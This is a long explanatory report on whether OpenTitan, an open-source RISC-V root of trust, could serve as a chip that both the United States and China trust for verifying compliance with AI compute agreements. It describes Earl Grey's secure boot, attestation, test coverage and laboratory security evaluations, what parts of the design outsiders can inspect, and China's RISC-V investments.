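# Open-source RISC-V roots of trust as a shared US-China basis for AI verification chips

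## What a verification chip does and why rivals might want an open one

A verification chip is a small processor that produces evidence about the use of AI hardware, so that one party to an agreement can check whether another is keeping to it. Interest in such chips comes from research on international limits for AI. Developers train and run the largest models on thousands of specialised processors, called AI accelerators, which inspectors can count and attach instruments to, unlike algorithms or data sets. Every security claim about a verification chip depends on its root of trust, a small piece of hardware that must behave correctly. OpenTitan is a root of trust with an openly published design. It uses RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor understands, and China has invested heavily in RISC-V. An open design based on this standard might allow the United States and China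 to rely on the same chip, although neither is likely to rely on one that the other designed or made.

### One record, two governments

Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the number of arithmetic operations anyone may use to train a model. In a data centre in one country, a verification chip counts the operations performed by the accelerator beside it. At the end of the month, the chip signs a record of the total and sends it to the other government, which has to decide whether to believe it.

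*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls the state trying to show its compliance the "prover" and the state weighing the evidence the "verifier". Under some agreements each state would be both, so American and Chinese officials would read each other's records.

The chip holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and the verifier holds a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a signature that the public key accepts, so a valid signature shows the official that someone with the private key signed exactly this record. For the record to be true as well, the key must never have left the chip, the counting program must be the one the two sides agreed on, the circuits must execute that program as written, and the chip must monitor all of the accelerator's activity.

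In secure boot, each piece of code checks the signature on the next before letting it run, starting at power-on with code that the manufacturer fixed in the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common addition, rollback protection, which blocks any version numbered below a minimum held in secure memory. Without it, an attacker could reinstall an old release with a known vulnerability. The paper also describes the usual physical attack, in which the attacker replaces the firmware (the low-level code that runs the device) and then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check. On an unprotected chip, this makes the check accept the replaced firmware.

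Attestation reports the result of secure boot to an outsider. In a typical exchange, the verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with a digital fingerprint of the software that started up, then sends both back with the signature. The verifier compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program. The random number prevents the prover from replaying an earlier answer. Harack and colleagues suggest a related exchange every few seconds, which would leave the prover little time to modify the hardware unnoticed.

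All of this depends on the root of trust. Harack and colleagues use the term for the private key itself, but in its wider sense it also includes the circuits that guard the key and run the first code at startup. If someone has sabotaged those circuits, the verifier receives a valid signature on a false statement.

Roots of trust are already ordinary products. *Tock* (2026), a paper by the developers of an operating system for small chips, lists Google's Ti50, a root of trust for Chromebook laptops, and OpenSK, a device for secure logins, among the system's early users. Makers of server hardware followed. Buyers of these products usually trust what the manufacturer says about the chip, and the manufacturer has a commercial reason to keep its word, but two rival states have no such relationship.

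### What each side fears

The verifier worries that the prover's engineers have left themselves a way to stop the count or sign false totals. Because the chip may have access to model weights, training data and perhaps military work, the prover worries that a verifier who had designed it could use it to send secrets out or switch off accelerators in a crisis. Petrie and Aarne's design goals cover both concerns, saying that the chip should have no backdoors for secret surveillance or control and no intentional flaws that would let insiders get round the rules.

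If the prover makes the chip, it can be confident that its secrets are safe, but the verifier has little reason to accept the chip's record. If the verifier makes it, the verifier can trust the record, but the prover has little reason to believe its secrets are safe. This is the argument for a mutually trusted chip, a single chip that both sides are willing to rely on.

The prover's fear has already affected trade. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recounts that China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, an accelerator made for the Chinese market. It also describes the Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require location verification on exported chips within 180 days and then have two government departments study further features, such as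 throttling. A commentator in the state newspaper China Daily replied in August 2025 that American politicians were turning commercial hardware into surveillance devices. The regulator acted on an allegation, and a joint verification scheme would have to survive similar ones, including those that are unfounded.

### Instruction set, processor core and root of trust

Each side can examine a published design for itself. However, discussions of "open" chips often conflate three different things, and the one where China and the United States already have the most in common is the least informative about security.

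RISC-V is an instruction set architecture, which CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines as the specification of how software controls a processor's hardware. RISC-V International, a Swiss body, manages the standard. Any design team may implement it for free, whereas Intel and Arm charge for licences to their architectures. American and Chinese firms both use RISC-V in chips ranging from simple controllers to complex systems.

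The RISC-V standard specifies what each instruction must do. For example, "add" must put the sum of two numbers in a given location. Designers choose the circuits that do this, and the standard doesn't limit what else they add. A chip could therefore execute every instruction correctly and still contain a few extra gates that copy the private key to an output pin when a secret sequence of bits arrives.

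A chip can use an open standard without being open itself, as Nvidia's products show. Each of its accelerators reportedly contains between 10 and 40 RISC-V processors, according to Petrie and Aarne, and some of them run a management unit with access to everything on the chip. The designs are generally proprietary, so an outside auditor can learn almost nothing about them from the RISC-V standard.

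An open processor core goes a step further than the standard. It is published design code (the human-readable description of a chip's logic) for one processor that implements the standard. For one such core, CVA6, Kourzanov and Anmol (2026), in *Reproducibility in open-source RISC-V HW flows*, packaged the tests and simulation models so that other engineers can rebuild them and get the same result. With an open core, an auditor can at least read the design of the circuits that carry out the instructions. But a bare core does not restrict which software may start, so it can run any program, and it has no protected place for a key.

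A complete open root of trust adds the parts that the core lacks. Examples from Petrie and Aarne's requirements for a verification processor include a secure random number generator, cryptographic functions that do not leak information through their timing or power use, defences against voltage attacks, a reliable clock, and an update process that works only with the right approvals. Each part needs its own audit, since a predictable random number generator can expose keys even if the core is flawless. OpenTitan, which Google helped to found in 2018 according to CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership*, is one such root of trust.

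Political arguments tend to blur the distinction between the RISC-V standard and the designs and chips that use it. An opinion writer in The Washington Times (2025) warned against depending on "an architecture our rivals can shape and tamper with". Chinese members of RISC-V International can help shape the standard, but everyone can read the text. Secret tampering is a danger for particular designs and chips, whatever instruction set they use. This also counts against enthusiasts for a shared chip, because a chip's use of RISC-V is no evidence that it is safe to share. RISC-V offers a joint project more modest benefits. Engineers in both countries already work with it, and neither side would need a licence from a company that the other's government could pressure.

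### Where the proposal comes from

The demand for openness comes most directly from three April 2025 reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) that ARIA, the British research funding agency, commissioned. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), starts from a gap in ordinary arms control. A trusted third party could inspect both sides and pass on only its conclusions, but it is very hard to find one that every major power would allow so deep into its AI programme, so the report proposes using hardware instead.

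In one proposed design, a "guarantee processor" sits between the accelerator and the outside world, and a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. The processor can read the instructions and data that pass in either direction. It encrypts what leaves and signs claims about what happened inside. Processors on many accelerators can pool their records, so a state could prove that it trained a model using fewer operations than an agreed limit, without disclosing the actual number. If someone opens the enclosure, a separate mechanism wipes the keys, and it could also disable the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses. The processor could also block computations that break a rule. The power to set the rules could lie with anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

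Each government would fear a device with that much access and power if it came from the other. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the device would have to be "fully open source and auditable" for all parties to trust it. They add that the supply chain would also have to be monitored to the satisfaction of every relevant party.

Openness is more realistic for this processor than for an accelerator. Petrie and Aarne point out that the processor can be smaller, simpler and less dependent on speed, and that its makers could publish the design without giving away trade secrets. Harack and colleagues add that even great powers may overlook flaws if they work alone or only with each other, whereas other states, companies and independent researchers can also check a public design. Large cash prizes for finding flaws would encourage them to look harder.

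The objection is that a flaw can stay hidden even in a published design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two published American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They think a detailed international review, with a justification for every design choice, would probably meet the concern, but they accept that a sufficiently suspicious state might insist on a new design made jointly from the start. This matters for OpenTitan because its origins are largely American, so Chinese engineers would be reviewing choices that other people had already made.

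According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the flexHEG reports recommend using OpenTitan or Caliptra, another open root of trust. In the third flexHEG report, Aarne and Petrie are more tentative, calling such projects promising examples that "might directly be used" and noting that they have limited resources. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists highly vetted open-source hardware for secure boot as an unsolved research problem, along with getting such designs into leading AI chips.

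Scher and Thiergart (2024) had already considered mutually trusted hardware in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which they invite readers to treat as an answer to how the American and Chinese governments would check each other. They write that a fast processor trusted by both sides may be difficult to design and that there is "limited precedent for it", citing OpenTitan. They cite OpenTitan again when discussing a mutually trusted data centre, where a verifier could rerun part of the prover's declared work, and note that open processors are far slower than current AI hardware.

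The speed gap is a much bigger problem for the trusted data centre than for the verification chip. The data centre has to repeat AI workloads, so it needs something close to a modern accelerator. Scher and Thiergart observe that a separate governance processor needs much less performance. A small controller may well be enough for counting, checking and signing, but the parties might want the processor to do more. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell accelerator. One unit is a small fraction of the accelerator, but rechecking its work is far more than a security controller can manage. In such a design, an open root of trust would hold the keys and attest to the software of a larger, faster processor, which would need its own audit.

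None of this is close to deployment. Petrie and Aarne set 2027 as the target for large-scale use, but in April 2026 Ansari said on-chip metering, including the flexHEG version, still needed research and development. Ansari cited an estimate that this work would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take a further four years to spread. Ansari also suggests a lower bar than making chips tamper-proof, which is to use hardware that reliably shows signs of interference, as seals do in nuclear inspections. In mid-2026, the engineering firm Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* described a pilot that uses Nvidia accelerators with taps on their network cables. Some researchers are designing systems with ["no need for mutually trusted chips"](*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*).

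No published source proposes that the United States and China design a root of trust together, on RISC-V or any other basis. Harack and colleagues come near it. They argue that new verification hardware "may have to be collaboratively designed and built", suggest that technical teams from rival states could work together as American and Soviet teams did on nuclear verification, and name the United States and China among the states that matter most, but they do not name a chip. Aarne and Petrie discuss both adapting OpenTitan and creating a new design through international collaboration, but they do not assign either task to the United States and China. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements, with categories for on-chip and off-chip verification but none for a jointly designed chip. The shared RISC-V root of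 trust thus combines ideas that different authors put forward separately, and nobody has yet published a cost estimate or a security review of the whole.

### The conditions it would have to meet

For the official in the example to believe the record, every step from the chip's design to its use under the treaty has to be secure. Engineers from both countries must first be able to read the complete design and satisfy themselves that it contains no deliberate weakness. Someone must then show that the factory made exactly that design. Baker and colleagues treat checking that a finished chip matches its design code as a separate research problem. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a survey from Oxford, concludes that no single technique gives enough protection.

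A correct chip can still produce false evidence if the wrong people hold its keys. Anyone who copies the private key can sign records without the chip, and anyone who can sign firmware can replace the counting program. The United States and China would both have to accept the procedure for loading the key into each chip and for approving every later update.

The law must also permit the work. American and Chinese engineers would need to exchange design files, test results and perhaps manufacturing data while their governments restrict trade in semiconductors. The project would also need a body to decide who may change the design, who pays for the audits, and what happens to chips already in service when a researcher finds a flaw or one state withdraws. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. They have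 not set up a body with any of these powers.

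## How OpenTitan works and which parts of it are public

Engineers in the United States and China can download most of OpenTitan without permission. The public repository is licensed under Apache 2.0, which lets companies modify and manufacture the design and keep their own additions private, according to OpenTitan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But the repository lacks some parts needed to manufacture the chip, including security circuits such as those that generate random numbers and detect tampering.

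lowRISC, a not-for-profit engineering company in Cambridge, England, maintains OpenTitan for a coalition that includes Google, ETH Zurich and the Taiwanese chip company Nuvoton. lowRISC's *OpenTitan* lists three chip-level designs. Earl Grey is a complete stand-alone chip, while Darjeeling and the smaller Peppermint are blocks for building into larger chips. A verification chip that sits beside an accelerator would look most like Earl Grey.

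### Inside the Earl Grey chip

Earl Grey is a microcontroller, a small computer with its processor, memory and connections on a single chip. OpenTitan's datasheet lists a processor clock of 100 MHz, 128 KiB of working memory and 1 MiB of flash memory for programs. This is far less than an AI accelerator has, but probably enough for counting and signing.

The processor, Ibex, is a 32-bit RISC-V core. Earl Grey runs two copies in lockstep, so both execute the same instructions, and the chip raises an alarm if their results differ. An attacker who flips a bit in one copy with a laser pulse has to cause the same error in the other to avoid the alarm. Ibex can also make each instruction take the same time regardless of the data, and insert dummy instructions, so that measurements of its timing or power use reveal less.

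Separate circuits do the computationally demanding cryptography. One encrypts data with the AES standard, two compute digital fingerprints (hashes), and a programmable accelerator called OTBN does the large-number arithmetic for public-key signatures. To sign the monthly total, the chip would hash the record in one of the two hash circuits and compute the signature in OTBN.

OpenTitan generates random numbers from physical noise, but its published design does not include the noise circuit. That circuit depends on the factory's manufacturing process, so OpenTitan's chip specification defines only the interface to it. OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* describes a companion block that turns noise into four parallel streams of raw bits at about 50 kHz. Open digital logic then runs health checks on the bits and uses them to seed a standard generator. The health checks can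 catch a broken source, such as one stuck on a single value. They would probably miss a source whose output looks random but is predictable to its designer.

The companion block also supplies the chip's clocks and power and contains the sensors that detect physical attacks. Nuvoton controls whether most of the block's countermeasures are on, according to the block's specification. Chinese and American auditors would therefore rely on one supplier's settings in circuits they could not read.

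A 2 KiB one-time-programmable memory, in which each bit can change only once, stores secrets and permanent settings. One setting is the chip's life-cycle state, such as testing, development, production or return to the maker for repair. The life-cycle controller controls access based on this state. In production, for example, it disables the debugging access that engineers need at the factory. If an attacker could put a production chip into the repair state, that would enable debugging access again.

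Any block that detects a fault sends an alert to a central alert handler. Software gets the first chance to respond. If it doesn't, because the processor has frozen or is under attack, the handler responds without it. Tamper sensors send each alert as a pair of opposite signals, so an attacker cannot suppress it by forcing a single wire to 0 or 1.

### One secure boot, step by step

OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, an early overview of the boot process, distinguishes two parties. The "Silicon Creator", which can never change, puts its public keys into the chip at manufacture. The "Silicon Owner" controls the chip at a given time and can transfer it to a new owner. The two may be the same organisation.

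At power-on, the hardware allows only the code in the ROM to run. OpenTitan's *ROM* notes that the factory fixes the contents of this 32 KiB read-only memory while making the silicon wafer. The source code is public, so both governments can study it. Correcting a mistake in the ROM requires making new chips, so the developers keep its code as simple as they can.

The ROM's main job is to check the next piece of code, the ROM extension, which the Silicon Creator can update. The flash memory has room for two copies, and the ROM tries the one with the newest security version first. A header on the code identifies the Creator key needed to check its signature. The ROM confirms that the chip holds this key and that the key is valid for the chip's life-cycle state. It then computes a hash of the code and selected facts about the chip, such as its identity number, and checks the signature against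 this hash. Because the hash includes those facts, the signer can restrict a release to particular chips. A treaty body might use this to approve a trial version for only ten test chips.

If the signature is valid, the ROM makes the extension executable and jumps to it. If not, the ROM tries the other version, and if that also fails, the chip does not start.

The ROM extension repeats the check on the owner's first program, using the owner's keys. It also has the key manager, a dedicated circuit, build the chip's root key from secrets that the Creator loaded at manufacture and information about the device, its health state and the ROM extension. Software cannot read the root key. If someone replaces the ROM extension, even with a validly signed version, the root key changes, and so does the identity key that the chip uses for attestation. A verifier would notice that the chip's identity no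 longer matched the one on file.

When the boot is for attestation, the extension writes a certificate describing the chip's software and hardware state and signs it with the Creator identity key. It must do this during the boot because the Creator's keys are unavailable afterwards. It then locks the Creator's part of the flash memory against changes and passes control to the owner's code. OpenTitan's *ROM_EXT* describes the same transfer of control in the current design.

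The overview specifies 3072-bit RSA signatures. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) reports that the production chips also support secure boot with SLH-DSA, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers.

In the treaty example, the counting program would be owner code. The Silicon Creator would control the layer below, including the code that writes the attestation certificate, so the two governments would have to agree on who fills each role.

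### What the tests cover

Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports functional and code coverage above 90%, both for the individual blocks and for Earl Grey as a whole, with more than 40,000 tests running nightly. Code coverage is the share of the design code that the tests exercise. Functional coverage is the share of situations the engineers listed beforehand that occurred during testing. OpenTitan's website now says the nightly suite runs "multiple times per week". OpenTitan's *Available Data* links to a public dashboard that shows the results and the state of each block.

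These figures are good evidence that the tests catch ordinary mistakes, but weaker evidence against sabotage. The tests compare the chip with its specification, so none of them is written to look for a hidden function. If hidden gates leak a key only when they receive one particular 128-bit number, a random test has one chance in 2<sup>128</sup> of triggering them. The gates might still appear in the coverage report as a condition that no test ever met, so auditors from both sides would do well to start with the code that the tests miss.

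They would also need to examine the waivers, because OpenTitan's sign-off rules for a block require each coverage item to be either complete or waived. The engineers responsible for a block propose promoting it to the next stage, but other reviewers can object in public.

Progress also varies between blocks. OpenTitan's *HMAC Checklist*, which covers one of the hashing circuits, marks items from the final verification stage as done or not applicable. OpenTitan's *OTBN Checklist*, which covers the circuit that computes signatures, marks items from the same stage, including 100% code coverage, as "Not Started". The OTBN checklist is for the current development version, which engineers are extending for new algorithms, so it does not show how thoroughly they tested the version in today's chips. The two governments would have to choose one exact version and review its test record.

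### Faults found before manufacture

An attacker can use a laser to make a chip malfunction. Ordinary tests assume that the chip is working normally, so they don't show whether its alarms would go off during such an attack. *SYNFI* (Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that checks this before the chip is made. The tool works on the netlist, the list of gates and connections that design software generates from the design code. It makes two copies of a small circuit and changes what one or more gates do in one of them. A solver then searches for a case in which the altered copy gives a wrong output without triggering an alarm.

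The team applied the tool to the AES circuit, which encrypts data by scrambling it over a fixed number of rounds. A counter tracks the rounds. If an attacker can make it skip ahead, the chip releases data after too few rounds, and the encryption is much easier to break. The counter in the original design had no protection, and 10 of the 18 single faults the team tried changed its value.

The redesigned version has three copies of the counting logic and keeps two counts, one going up and one going down. Their sum should equal the total number of rounds, so a change to either count triggers an alarm. Nasahl and colleagues proved that no single fault could alter the count undetected in the state they tested, but about 45 of 34,652 double faults still could. The protected circuit was nearly eight times the size of the original. The team contributed this and other fixes to OpenTitan before the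 chip went to the factory. They also confirmed that a fault could not move the life-cycle controller from production into the repair state.

Such a proof covers only the faults and circuit states that the engineers specify. For the protected counter, the team checked only the step from one to two, arguing that this was enough to show that the design software had not removed the protection. The method also does not cover attacks that exploit faults with no effect on the output. Six of the seven authors worked at Google or lowRISC, and the main analysis used a commercial gate library that outsiders cannot freely obtain. But the tool is open, and the team also ran it on a netlist made with open-source software, an analysis that a Chinese laboratory could repeat.

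Different methods find different flaws. SYNFI confirmed that lockstep would catch a fault in Ibex's program counter, the register that tracks the next instruction. lowRISC's *OpenTitan’s pre-silicon security simulation and verification* reports that lowRISC and partners including French and Austrian researchers used a later method to find a weakness in the lockstep design, which engineers fixed before manufacture. CEA-List, a French institute that developed its analysis method with Graz University of Technology, calls the outcome the first demonstration that a processor and its boot code can withstand such attacks.

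lowRISC also describes a case closer to what two suspicious governments would want from an open design. OpenTitan protects secrets by masking, which splits each secret into random shares so that the chip's power use does not reveal it. In 2023, researchers from universities in Germany and Belgium asked to analyse the masked AES circuit. It passed, but because the researchers could read the design, they were able to point out a potential weakness in the generator that supplied its random numbers. lowRISC replaced the generator and repeated the tests before the first production chips. Nobody has suggested that the weakness was deliberate, but a planted flaw might well also look like a reasonable design choice with a subtle defect in its randomness.

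### The Fraunhofer laboratory evaluation

Simulations leave out much of what happens in real silicon. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, from the German applied security research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, describes tests on finished chips, both engineering samples and production parts. The team exposed the silicon with chemical etching and precision milling, and located important circuits by the faint light they emit while working. It attacked the Ibex core, the memory, the OTBN accelerator and the other cryptographic accelerators. Some attacks tried to extract keys from side channels (unintended signals such as power use), and others used laser or electromagnetic pulses to make the chip deviate from its intended behavior.

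The evaluation assumed a very capable attacker with physical access to the chip. This is the right assumption for a treaty, because the prover would hold the verification chip in its own building and could use a state laboratory to attack it.

Fraunhofer AISEC published the list of targets, the methods and, with its partners, the test software. It did not publish measurements, success rates or a list of the weaknesses it found. It announced that the work led to "several hardening measures" that benefit future production runs and deployments, but did not name them. If some of the measures require changes to the circuits, chips already in use will not have them. A government deciding whether to rely on Earl Grey would need the full report.

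Both accounts use the word "independent", but Fraunhofer AISEC worked with the design teams at Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton, and has since joined the OpenTitan coalition as its testing partner. This is normal in commercial security testing, but Beijing would hardly accept it as a substitute for tests in its own laboratories. The laboratory's EAL 7 certification, the top level of the international Common Criteria scheme, applies to the laboratory site, not to the chip. lowRISC's *OpenTitan’s Physical Security Testing Framework* says that OpenTitan "aims to achieve" high-level certification.

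Other laboratories can build on the open test software, which includes more than 230 tests. One part runs on a computer and controls the lasers, pulse generators or oscilloscopes. The other runs on the chip and switches a pin when a sensitive operation begins, so that the equipment can inject a fault or record at the right moment. Getting suitable chips may be harder. lowRISC says they are not on open sale, and a laboratory that took one out of a Chromebook could not simply load the test program, because the chip runs only code that its owner has signed. lowRISC also reserves some of its fault-simulation tools for paying members.

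### From engineering samples to Chromebooks

Google's reasons for starting the project resemble the problem between the two governments. Google began shipping devices with other companies' roots of trust in 2009, but it had little or no access to their source code. By 2014 it had concluded that it needed its own root of trust. Building one gave Google a chip that it trusted unilaterally. The coalition it formed with lowRISC and other partners announced OpenTitan in November 2019, according to OpenTitan's timeline.

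lowRISC's *OpenTitan’s RTL Freeze* records that the developers froze Earl Grey's design code in June 2023, when it contained 34 distinct blocks. The design went to the factory that November, and the coalition had validated sample chips by February 2024. Nuvoton began fabricating the production version in February 2025. Chromebooks containing it were on sale by March 2026, and in July lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026) described the chip as in mass production.

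Use in data centres would be more relevant to AI verification, but the evidence for it is unclear. In March 2026 Google said it was preparing OpenTitan for its data centres and expected to finish later in the year. No public announcement had confirmed this by early December. Fraunhofer AISEC's undated account says "soon" in one paragraph but refers to chips "integrated into servers" in another. lowRISC mentions "several Google products and services" without naming them. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, Google's own Titan chip served as the root of trust in its data centres in January 2025.

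Earl Grey 2, a successor still being designed, will add stronger memory protection and more algorithms that resist quantum computers. lowRISC expects the design work to continue in public through the first half of 2027. The new chip will also use a different manufacturing process, so an audit of the first chip's analogue and memory circuits would not carry over to it. The two governments could start with the first chip, which has already been manufactured, or wait for the better one.

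### What an outsider can and cannot inspect

lowRISC says that anyone building a chip from OpenTitan also needs proprietary parts, namely analogue circuits such as the noise source and tamper sensors, memory and power circuits from the foundry, and vendor-specific software. The owners of these parts typically sell them or keep the source closed. Google's 2025 announcement was less exact in promising a chip "with a fully transparent design and origin".

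| Layer | Open to an outsider | Closed to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Design code | The digital logic, including Ibex, the accelerators and the alert handler | Any late fixes that the manufacturer has not contributed back |
| Firmware | Boot ROM, cryptographic library and reference firmware | Vendor-specific software |
| Test suites | Functional tests, results for each block and the physical-attack tests | Some fault-simulation tools and the documents for certification |
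| Layout | None | The final netlist and the geometric pattern sent to the factory |
| Process design kit | None | The foundry's manufacturing files and its library of gates |
| Memory | The controllers and the logic that scrambles stored data | The flash, working-memory and one-time-programmable cells |
| Analogue blocks | A description of the interface | The noise source, clocks, power circuits and tamper sensors |
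| Packaging | The finished package, which a laboratory can open | Assembly files and records |

Even for the top row of the table, the public code may differ from what is manufactured. OpenTitan's *Generalized Project Milestone Definitions*, a template for its chip projects, schedules a freeze of the public code well before manufacture. Engineers may then make late corrections through change orders, and contribute the fixes back to the public code "as necessary" once they have tested the silicon. A vendor can also develop the closed parts with no outside access, and the final checklist before manufacture is confidential by default. An auditor therefore has to ask Nuvoton which version of the code it used and what it changed, even after reading the whole repository.

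The digital logic is still most of what an auditor would want to read, and engineers in either country can also run it. They can simulate the chip in software or load the design onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure. The FPGA version replaces the closed noise source with a simple pseudo-random generator, so engineers can't use it to test the noise source, which is the circuit that most needs their attention.

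Paying members of the project see somewhat more, including integration guides and certification documents. A joint project could ask the foundry and Nuvoton to show the remaining files to inspectors from both states under a confidentiality agreement. That might satisfy the two governments, but it would exclude third countries and independent researchers from the review. The joint project could instead design new analogue circuits and publish them, but this would be expensive, and the foundry might still insist on keeping its manufacturing files secret. Reading the files would also not show whether the factory had followed them.

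### Caliptra and the choice for a stand-alone chip

Caliptra, the other open root of trust that researchers recommend for verification hardware, is a block inside a larger chip. Microsoft, Google and AMD announced it in 2022, and Nvidia joined later. An early article, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, describes a self-contained "island" with its own RISC-V core, read-only memory and cryptographic circuits, which takes up less than one square millimetre. It measures the firmware that the surrounding chip loads and attests to the result. The original design left out updates, recovery and change of ownership so that many companies could adopt it with little extra work.

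Caliptra depends on other parts of the chip. In the *Reference ROM Specification* from CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware group that hosts the project, a companion controller configures Caliptra, locks the settings, handles any transfer of ownership and sends the command to start loading firmware. An audit would have to include this controller and the wiring that connects it and Caliptra to the rest of the chip.

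Caliptra has one advantage in openness, a public security review. The report, by the security consultancy NCC Group (2023), lists its test goals, including whether an attacker could bypass the firmware check and whether measurements could be "silently dropped". The second goal is very close to a treaty verifier's concern, since a dropped measurement would let unapproved code run without appearing in the attestation. Fraunhofer AISEC's public account of Earl Grey has nothing as detailed.

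Earl Grey is the better starting point for a stand-alone verification chip. It has its own program memory, boot process, update mechanism and tamper sensors, and it already exists as a separate part. Inspectors could remove one from a server and test it without access to the accelerator. Caliptra would be built into the accelerator, whose manufacturer controls everything around it. Most leading accelerators have American manufacturers, so China would again have to trust a chip that the US designed.

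On the other hand, Caliptra sits inside the accelerator and can measure its firmware, whereas a separate chip like Earl Grey has access only to the data that reaches it over its connections. Those connections are also slow. Earl Grey's USB port runs at 12 megabits per second, the "full speed" of an old standard, which is far too slow to monitor an accelerator's traffic. Earl Grey could sign a count made by another device, but it could not produce the count itself from raw data.

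Earl Grey can supervise a faster device. The chip specification describes a passthrough mode in which Earl Grey sits between another processor and the flash memory that stores that processor's firmware. A larger processor could then do the monitoring while Earl Grey checked the larger processor's firmware and held the signing key. If the two countries designed the larger processor themselves, they could instead build an OpenTitan block into it. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024), from the University of Bologna, adapts Earl Grey for use inside larger chips, and the American company Rivos has announced server processors that contain Darjeeling.

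## China's RISC-V programme and its own roots of trust

China has put public money, research staff and standards work into RISC-V, largely to depend less on processor architectures that foreign companies own. Little of this effort has gone into open roots of trust. Chinese standards bodies worked on hardware security separately, and the modules they specified can be built without RISC-V.

### Policy and money

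In March 2025, Reuters reported that eight government bodies were drafting the first national guidance on using RISC-V chips (Pan and Goh, *Exclusive-China to publish policy to boost RISC-V chip use nationwide, sources say*). It is unclear whether Beijing issued the guidance, but broader government plans include RISC-V. In its *2025-2026 Action Plan for the Stable Growth of the Electronic Information Manufacturing Industry* (2025), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promised to speed up the RISC-V industry's development through research, standards, applications and "internationalized cooperation". In April 2026, Vice Minister Xiong Jijun named faster deployment of RISC-V as a priority for the five-year plan that runs to 2030, according to China Policy's *MIIT pushes RISC-V, AI devices and standardisation as 15th 5-year plan priorities*.

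Cities and provinces have also put their own money into RISC-V. A late-2025 planning study by the Chongqing Economy and Information Technology Commission surveys these investments. In Hefei, a municipal investment group and the chip company GigaDevice are putting 5 billion yuan (about $735 million) into a plant for RISC-V chips. Chengdu's high-tech zone has a 1 billion yuan RISC-V fund, and Zhejiang province gave the same amount to a research centre that designs processors for large AI models. The study was written to help Chongqing catch up with these cities and rarely gives sources for its figures, so the figures are better read as announced plans than as audited spending.

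The government also uses national standards. In January 2026 China's committee for integrated circuit standards invited proposals for new RISC-V standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. The topics range from Chinese versions of the base instruction set to testing, certification and process design kits. The chips covered include controllers for wearables and cars, server processors and AI processors. SESEC's summary mentions no standard for a security chip or a root of trust.

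### Open and closed processor designs

The most important open design from this programme is XiangShan, a high-performance processor core. The Institute of Computing Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, started the project in 2019 and publishes the code on GitHub, according to XiangShan's *导引 Introduction*. Sixteen companies joined a consortium to support it. The Beijing Open Source IC Academy, which now runs much of the work, was founded in December 2021 with registered capital of 79 million yuan (about $12 million) and began operating about four months later, as Li reported in *Beijing Open Source IC Academy officially goes into operation to promote RISC-V*. The academy has since assembled more than 600 researchers for RISC-V hardware and 400 for software, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Advances Open-source Chip Ecosystem with RISC-V Breakthroughs*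 (2026).

Bao Yungang, the deputy director of the institute that started XiangShan, calls it the most powerful open-source RISC-V core in the world. He cites a score of 16.5 points per gigahertz on SPEC CPU2006, a standard speed test. Three months later, the Chinese business site Huxiu's article *英伟达Vera CPU即将进入中国客户下单系统，中国RISC-V高性能计算迎战* (2026) gave 14.78 for China's open high-performance core, possibly for a different version. Either score would put XiangShan far ahead of OpenTitan's small Ibex core, but the test doesn't measure security.

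XiangShan is a bare core, not a root of trust. Its designers built it to run a full operating system quickly, which makes it much larger than Ibex and harder to audit. It might still serve as the fast processor that monitors an accelerator's traffic, under the supervision of an OpenTitan chip. Each country would then rely partly on a design led by its own engineers.

Alibaba's XuanTie cores are only partly open. The company published the design code of several in 2021 but sells licences for newer ones. According to the Chongqing study, 52.5 million XuanTie microprocessors shipped in 2023, about 35% of the Chinese market, and Alibaba uses the C930, a XuanTie server processor, in its own data centres.

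Other companies mostly keep their designs private. Huxiu counts at least five commercial suppliers with cores above 15 points per gigahertz, some as high as 18, so the fastest Chinese designs are probably closed. Companies also combine open and closed cores in one chip. The startup SpacemiT announced a server chip in October 2026 with 46 RISC-V cores, and ServerNews' *46 ядер RISC-V и 8 каналов DDR5* (2026) lists six of them as XiangShan cores and 40 as the company's own. An auditor could read the public code for the six XiangShan cores, but SpacemiT would have to confirm that it had not changed them and open its files for the other 40.

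### How widely China uses RISC-V

The consultancy Frost & Sullivan estimates that the Chinese market for RISC-V "main control chips" grew from 1.1 billion yuan in 2021 to 37.7 billion yuan (about $5.5 billion) in 2025, and forecasts that it will reach 219.4 billion yuan by 2030. The state newspaper China Daily published these figures in *RISC-V summit in Shenzhen highlights China's booming chip design industry* (2026), a report on a trade event whose speakers had an incentive to be optimistic. The article does not define "main control chips".

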